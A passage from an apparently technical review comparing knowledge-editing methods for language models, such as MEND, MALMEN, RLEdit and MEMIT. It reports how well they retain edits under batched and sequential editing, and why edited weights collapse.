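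These documents conflict more than those in ordinary use, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a deployed system. The LoRA model was also damaged in other ways, since its perplexity had roughly tripled. However, the size of the weight changes alone does not explain its loss of judgement. In a related test, Anand measured how well the model's confidence separated its right choices from its wrong ones when a document contradicted what it remembered. The edits raised the error score by 0.107, while random weight changes of the same size raised it by 0.005. With zsRE in place of CounterFact, the edits raised it by 0.074, although only 66 questions were suitable for that test.

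## Whether single edits predict many edits

The fifth premise is that an editor that can make one correction can also make the hundreds that follow. In the single-edit tests of 2021, researchers made one edit, scored the model and restored the original weights before the next item. In batched editing, they compute many edits from the same base model and apply them in one update. In sequential editing, each edit starts from the model produced by the previous edit. Anyone who maintains a deployed model has to edit sequentially, perhaps in small batches, because mistakes are discovered over time.

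Restoring the weights after each edit hides interference between edits. If a maintainer corrects the capital of Namibia on Monday and the name of a prime minister on Tuesday, the second edit may bring back the wrong capital, but a single-edit test doesn't check for this. Side effects that are negligible for one edit can also add up. Learned editors have a further problem because they train on the base model's original weights but have to work on different ones after a few edits.

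### Early results with small numbers of edits

Mitchell and colleagues already tested batches of edits in their 2021 paper on MEND. They trained an editor for each batch size and applied each batch by adding up the weight changes MEND computed for the individual edits. The table shows edit success on zsRE with BART-base as a percentage, including rewordings. Editable Neural Networks is a 2020 method by Sinitsin and colleagues.

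| Edits applied at once | MEND | Editable Neural Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 99 |
| 5 | 97 | 94 |
| 25 | 89 | 35 |
| 75 | 78 | 16 |
| 125 | 67 | 11 |

The two methods differ by one point on single edits but by 56 points on 125 edits, so the single-edit scores did not predict the gap. MEND's drawdown rose from 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, about a twentieth of BART-base's accuracy before editing.

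In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase and colleagues made ten edits in a row before scoring the model. They compared a tuned fine-tuning baseline with two versions of SLAG, their learned editor, one trained on single edits and the other on sequences of ten. The table gives percentages.

| Editor | FEVER: edit success | FEVER: other verdicts unchanged | zsRE: edit success | zsRE: other answers unchanged |
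|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned fine-tuning | 92.81 | 91.86 | 82.71 | 40.49 |
| SLAG, trained on single edits | 74.13 | 39.86 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| SLAG, trained on sequences of ten | 91.27 | 70.30 | 87.57 | 47.19 |

On zsRE, the SLAG version trained on one edit at a time succeeded on 94.29% of single edits, but its success rate fell to almost zero after ten edits. Training on sequences of edits fixed this and put SLAG ahead of fine-tuning. On FEVER, fine-tuning was still better. Its edit success was about the same as that of the better SLAG version, but it left far more verdicts unchanged and raised accuracy by 1.16 points, while SLAG lowered it by 11.96.

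Extrapolating from a single-edit score can overestimate or underestimate retention after ten edits, depending on the editor and the dataset. If each edit changed a new random share of the other answers, fine-tuning's 98.80% retention on FEVER would fall to 0.988¹⁰, or about 89%, after ten edits, which is close to the measured 91.86%. For SLAG trained on single edits, the same calculation predicts 85%, but the measured figure is 39.86%. For fine-tuning on zsRE, it predicts 5%, but the measured figure is 40.49%, probably because the same unstable answers kept changing.

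### Transformer-Patcher: one neuron per mistake

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, extended the test to longer sequences and kept BERT-base on FEVER and BART-base on zsRE. They went through a stream of items and edited only when the current model gave a wrong answer. The target was the correct answer, so an editor that did nothing would score zero.

Their editor leaves the original weights alone and adds neurons to the last feed-forward layer. Each neuron in such a layer has a key, which it compares with the incoming vector q, and a value, which it adds to the output in proportion to the match. With one extra neuron, the layer's output becomes

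FFN(q) + a · v, where a = Act(q · k + b).

Here k, v and b are the new neuron's key, value and bias, and Act is the layer's activation function, which is zero or close to zero for clearly negative inputs. If the neuron stays inactive, the model behaves exactly as before. Correcting a FEVER verdict takes one neuron, and correcting a zsRE answer takes one neuron for each wrong token.

Training has to make the neuron respond to the mistake and little else. The team stored 40,000 vectors from inputs the model had already processed and added a training penalty for any response of the neuron to them. Without this penalty, only 21% of the zsRE edits were still in place at the end of a sequence, and the model kept 15% of its test accuracy.

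The next table gives average percentages over 20 sequences, with about 63 initial mistakes each on FEVER and 139 on zsRE. "Success" is the share of edits that gave the right answer immediately afterward, "kept" is the share of edits still in place at the end, and "accuracy" is the share of the original test accuracy that remained.

| Editor | FEVER: success | FEVER: kept | FEVER: accuracy | zsRE: success | zsRE: kept | zsRE: accuracy |
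|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100 | 83 | 99.4 | 100 | 43 | 91.0 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 14 | 28 | 65.0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 4 | 6 | 65.2 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer-Patcher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99 | 99.6 |

Fine-tuning made every zsRE edit successfully but later lost more than half of them. A single-edit test cannot detect this loss because it scores each edit only right after it is made. The learned editors failed more completely. On FEVER, accuracy fell to 65% of the original 76.9%, or about 50%, which is chance level. Huang and colleagues found that both learned editors worked for the first few edits and then stopped producing valid ones. They attribute this to the editors' training on the original weights. Retraining an editor after every edit would have taken hours each time.

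In a longer run on zsRE, the team fed in all the editing data as one stream, on which the unedited model made 2,766 mistakes. Transformer-Patcher needed only 2,308 edits, because some of them also fixed mistakes that had not come up yet. At the end, the model retained 97% of the edits and 94.8% of its test accuracy. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty needed 2,821 edits, more than the original number of mistakes, and retained 14% of those edits.

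These results are strong, and the edits corrected mistakes the model actually made. But the edits carried over to about 82% of rewordings, below the best single-edit scores, and the team measured side effects only by accuracy. The model also grows with every mistake it corrects, by a total of 4.5% over the long zsRE run.

### MALMEN: combining a batch by least squares

MEND's decline in large batches has a mathematical explanation. For edit j, let uⱼ be the vector that enters a layer and Sⱼ the weight change that the editor proposes. On its own, this change would shift the layer's output for uⱼ by dⱼ = Sⱼuⱼ. But MEND adds up the changes for all the edits, so the output shifts by dⱼ plus the effect of every other edit's change on uⱼ. If the input vectors are similar, these extra terms can cancel the intended shift.

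Edits that work alone can fall short when added together, as a small invented example shows. A layer has one output, and two edits have the inputs u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.8, 0.6). The first edit should raise the output by 1, and the second should lower it by 1. The simplest weight changes are (1, 0) for the first edit and (−0.8, −0.6) for the second, and each works perfectly alone. Their sum, (0.2, −0.6), raises the first output by 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.2, a fifth of the shift each edit needs. The weight change (1, −3) would achieve both shifts exactly.

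Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, introduced MALMEN, which looks for such a joint solution. It keeps MEND's network but replaces the sum with a least-squares problem. With the inputs as columns of a matrix U and the desired shifts as columns of D, it finds the weight change S that minimises

‖SU − D‖² + λ‖S‖²,

and the solution is S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹. The term with λ keeps the weight change from becoming too large. In the example, the exact solution is about five times as long as the sum, so it may disturb other inputs more.

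Tan and colleagues compared the two ways of combining 512 edits. On FEVER with BERT-base, edit success was 79.1% with the sum and 93.0% with least squares. On zsRE with GPT-2, the figures were 52.2% and 99.7%. MALMEN also made 8,192 zsRE edits to GPT-J at once, with a success rate of 99.7% on the edited questions and 92.8% on rewordings. The zsRE targets were correct answers, but the team did not restrict the edits to questions the model had got wrong. They measured side effects on zsRE by accuracy on Natural Questions, which was about 25% for GPT-J after these edits, so the measure gives little indication of how many answers changed.

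Batches also create a problem on FEVER that single edits do not have. Every target in this test was the opposite of the label that BERT had been fine-tuned on, so a model could make all the edits in a batch by reversing its verdicts in general. Tan and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning did something like this, because slightly different learning rates either badly damaged verdicts on unrelated claims or failed to make the edits. Testing on unrelated claims reveals this shortcut, and BERT kept about 90% of its predictions on them after being edited with MALMEN.

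MALMEN still needs all the corrections in advance. When the next batch arrives, the weights have changed, and the editor no longer matches them, as with MEND.

### RLEdit: training on the whole sequence

*Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested MALMEN in this situation, with 8,000 edits in 400 successive batches of 20. The paper's own editor, RLEdit, extends the idea behind SLAG, that an editor should be trained on sequences of edits if it has to make them. The paper describes editing as a reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent learns actions that lead to high total reward. The editor is the agent, a weight change is an action, and the current model together with the next facts is the state.

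At each step of training, the editor receives the fine-tuning gradient of the current model, as MEND does, and outputs a weight change. The reward for step t is

rₜ = −(L_base + L_back + η‖ΔW‖²).

L_base combines the loss on the new facts with the KL divergence from the original model on unrelated inputs. L_back applies these losses to the ten preceding steps, with less weight on older steps, so that the editor is also penalised for damaging recent edits. The last term penalises large weight changes. The team updates the editor only after a complete sequence, by back-propagating the total reward.

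The table gives the percentage of edits in place after all 8,000, for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

| Editor | FEVER, Llama-3 | FEVER, Mistral | zsRE, Llama-3 | zsRE, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MALMEN | 0.01 | 16.67 | 9.87 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 94.22 | 32.74 | 86.83 | 0 |
| RLEdit | 95.34 | 88.99 | 89.42 | 71.12 |

MALMEN's success with one batch of thousands of edits evidently does not carry over to hundreds of small batches, although it still reached 94.56% on FEVER with a third model, Gemma-2-9B. Li and colleagues also retrained MEND and MALMEN on the edited model every three batches. On Llama-3, this raised MALMEN's success on zsRE only from 9.87% to 12.23%. Retraining should have helped more if the mismatch between editor and weights were the whole problem, so the model was probably already damaged.

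Training on sequences of edits accounts for nearly all of RLEdit's advantage. In a test with 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3, removing this training lowered success from 88.65% to 0.62%, while removing the look back at earlier edits lowered it by 0.03 percentage points. Looking back may matter more in longer sequences.

The table's comparison with AlphaEdit is imperfect because the methods did not all make the same edits. Learned editors used the zsRE data from the MEND paper, while methods such as AlphaEdit used the version from the MEMIT paper. FEVER's targets are split equally between two labels, so a model that always outputs one label would score about 50%. MEND scored 50.93% on FEVER with Gemma-2 and preserved 0.36% of unrelated answers, as one would expect from a broken model that mostly outputs one label. Finally, the team compared the model's most probable output with the target and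 did not let it write freely. When Gu and colleagues had a judge mark freely written answers, RLEdit's score fell far more than AlphaEdit's.

### A thousand edits under realistic scoring

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence and evaluated them with their realistic procedure of free generation and a judge. The table compares the zsRE results with the single-edit scores, in percent and averaged over the models.

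| Editor | One edit, realistic | 1,000 edits, usual scoring | 1,000 edits, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 57.0 | 91.3 | 33.2 |
| MEND | 50.4 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 72.3 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| MEMIT | 73.2 | 4.1 | 0 |
| GRACE | 3.5 | 31.1 | 3.0 |
| WISE | 8.8 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

ROME and MEMIT were the best editors for a single edit but among the worst for a thousand, so even a carefully scored single-edit test would have led a maintainer to choose the wrong method for making many edits. On QAEdit, where every edit corrects a real mistake, FT-M averaged 40.5% and the other editors averaged about 2.8%.

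FT-M leads, but it does heavy damage to unrelated answers. Its realistic locality score averaged 80% after single zsRE edits and 7% after 1,000. Its success rate was 51.7% on Llama-2-7B-chat but 1.3% on Llama-3-8B. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer, but almost none of its edits worked.

To track the decline, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20, retesting all earlier batches after each new one. The first batch did well initially but did worse after every later batch, and the later batches were less successful even when first tested. Larger batches did not solve the problem. On 1,000 QAEdit edits with this model, MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch and FT-M with one edit per batch, but neither reached 30%.

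This study did not test the three editors built for many edits (Transformer-Patcher, MALMEN and RLEdit), so it does not show that sequential editing is impossible. Gu and colleagues also let edits accumulate, and their zsRE results suggest that newer methods such as AlphaEdit do better.

### Why edited weights collapse

Two 2026 papers propose explanations for why ROME, MEMIT and related editors fail abruptly. These editors treat a weight matrix W as a memory in which a key vector k, representing a subject and relation, retrieves a value vector v = Wk. An edit computes a new value and changes W so that k retrieves it.

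Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, traced the collapse to the size of these values. In the simplest form of the update, the edit removes what W previously did with k and writes in the new value, so the squared size of the matrix changes by

(‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖².

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. The team then found by measurement that a larger matrix leads the editor to compute still longer new values. This feedback loop makes the weights grow roughly exponentially with the number of edits. Limiting the size of each step does not break the loop, because the value the editor finally writes can still grow.

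The proposed remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling, rescales each new value to a fixed length before writing it, using a length obtained from trial edits on the unedited model. When all 19,086 zsRE edits were made one at a time on Llama-3-8B, edit success was 0.95% for MEMIT, 22.30% for AlphaEdit, 81.59% for RLEdit and 93.17% with Norm-Anchor Scaling. With the scaling, accuracy on unrelated questions was 32.15%, compared with 32.09% before editing. Because controlling the length prevented the collapse, this experiment is stronger evidence that growth in length causes the collapse than the observed growth alone.

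Liu and colleagues write that their strategy was the only one without clear degradation, but AlphaEdit scored slightly higher on zsRE with Qwen2.5-7B, at 97.25% against 96.84%. Their scoring probably also gave credit for partly correct answers, since unedited Llama-3 got 36.11% on the zsRE edits, which is hard to explain otherwise. The margin over MEMIT is far too large for this to matter, but the share of usable answers could be well below 93%.

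Zhang and colleagues studied the direction of the changes. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into separate input-output mappings ordered by strength. In Llama-3's feed-forward layers, the strongest mappings, which accounted for 5% of the summed singular values, alone recovered about 62.6% of the model's original performance on general language tasks. Random disturbances to the strongest mappings also did much more harm than equally large disturbances to weak ones.

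The team tracked these mappings through 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, made in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and general ability held up for about ten rounds but had almost collapsed by the twentieth, when the strongest directions were nearly at right angles to the original ones. Their remedy, REVIVE, removes every component of an update that involves a protected direction. MEMIT with REVIVE reached 83.45% success on Llama-3 after 10,000 zsRE edits in rounds of 100, by the most-probable-answer score. The evidence for the diagnosis comes from CounterFact, whose false targets may disrupt the weights more than true corrections would.

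The two explanations are compatible, because updates that keep growing will eventually be among the strongest components of the matrix and displace the original ones. Neither paper's main zsRE results come from free generation scored by a judge, so it is unclear how many of these edits a user would notice.

### Corrections outside the weights, and periodic fine-tuning

Storing corrections as text avoids cumulative damage to the weights, but the system has to retrieve the right correction, which becomes harder as the store grows. In the long zsRE run, Huang and colleagues also tested SERA, a variant of the memory-based editor SERAC. It kept 97% of its edits, and its edits carried over to 90% of rewordings, better than Transformer-Patcher. However, it needed 3,558 edits, more than the 2,766 mistakes the original model had made, and test accuracy fell to 69.4% of its original level. The likely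 cause is that stored corrections increasingly matched unrelated questions.

Huang and colleagues suggest patching each mistake immediately, then fine-tuning the original model on all the accumulated mistakes and discarding the patches. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* gives some support to the fine-tuning step, since it reports success with repeated passes over many facts. The patches only have to work until the next round of fine-tuning, and Transformer-Patcher's results on 2,308 edits suggest that this is feasible for small models.

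Editing a model on a stream of zsRE questions still differs from keeping it current, because the order of the questions is unrelated to when facts changed. WikiBigEdit, a 2025 benchmark built from successive snapshots of Wikidata, is closer to this task, and Liu and colleagues include it in their supplementary tests.
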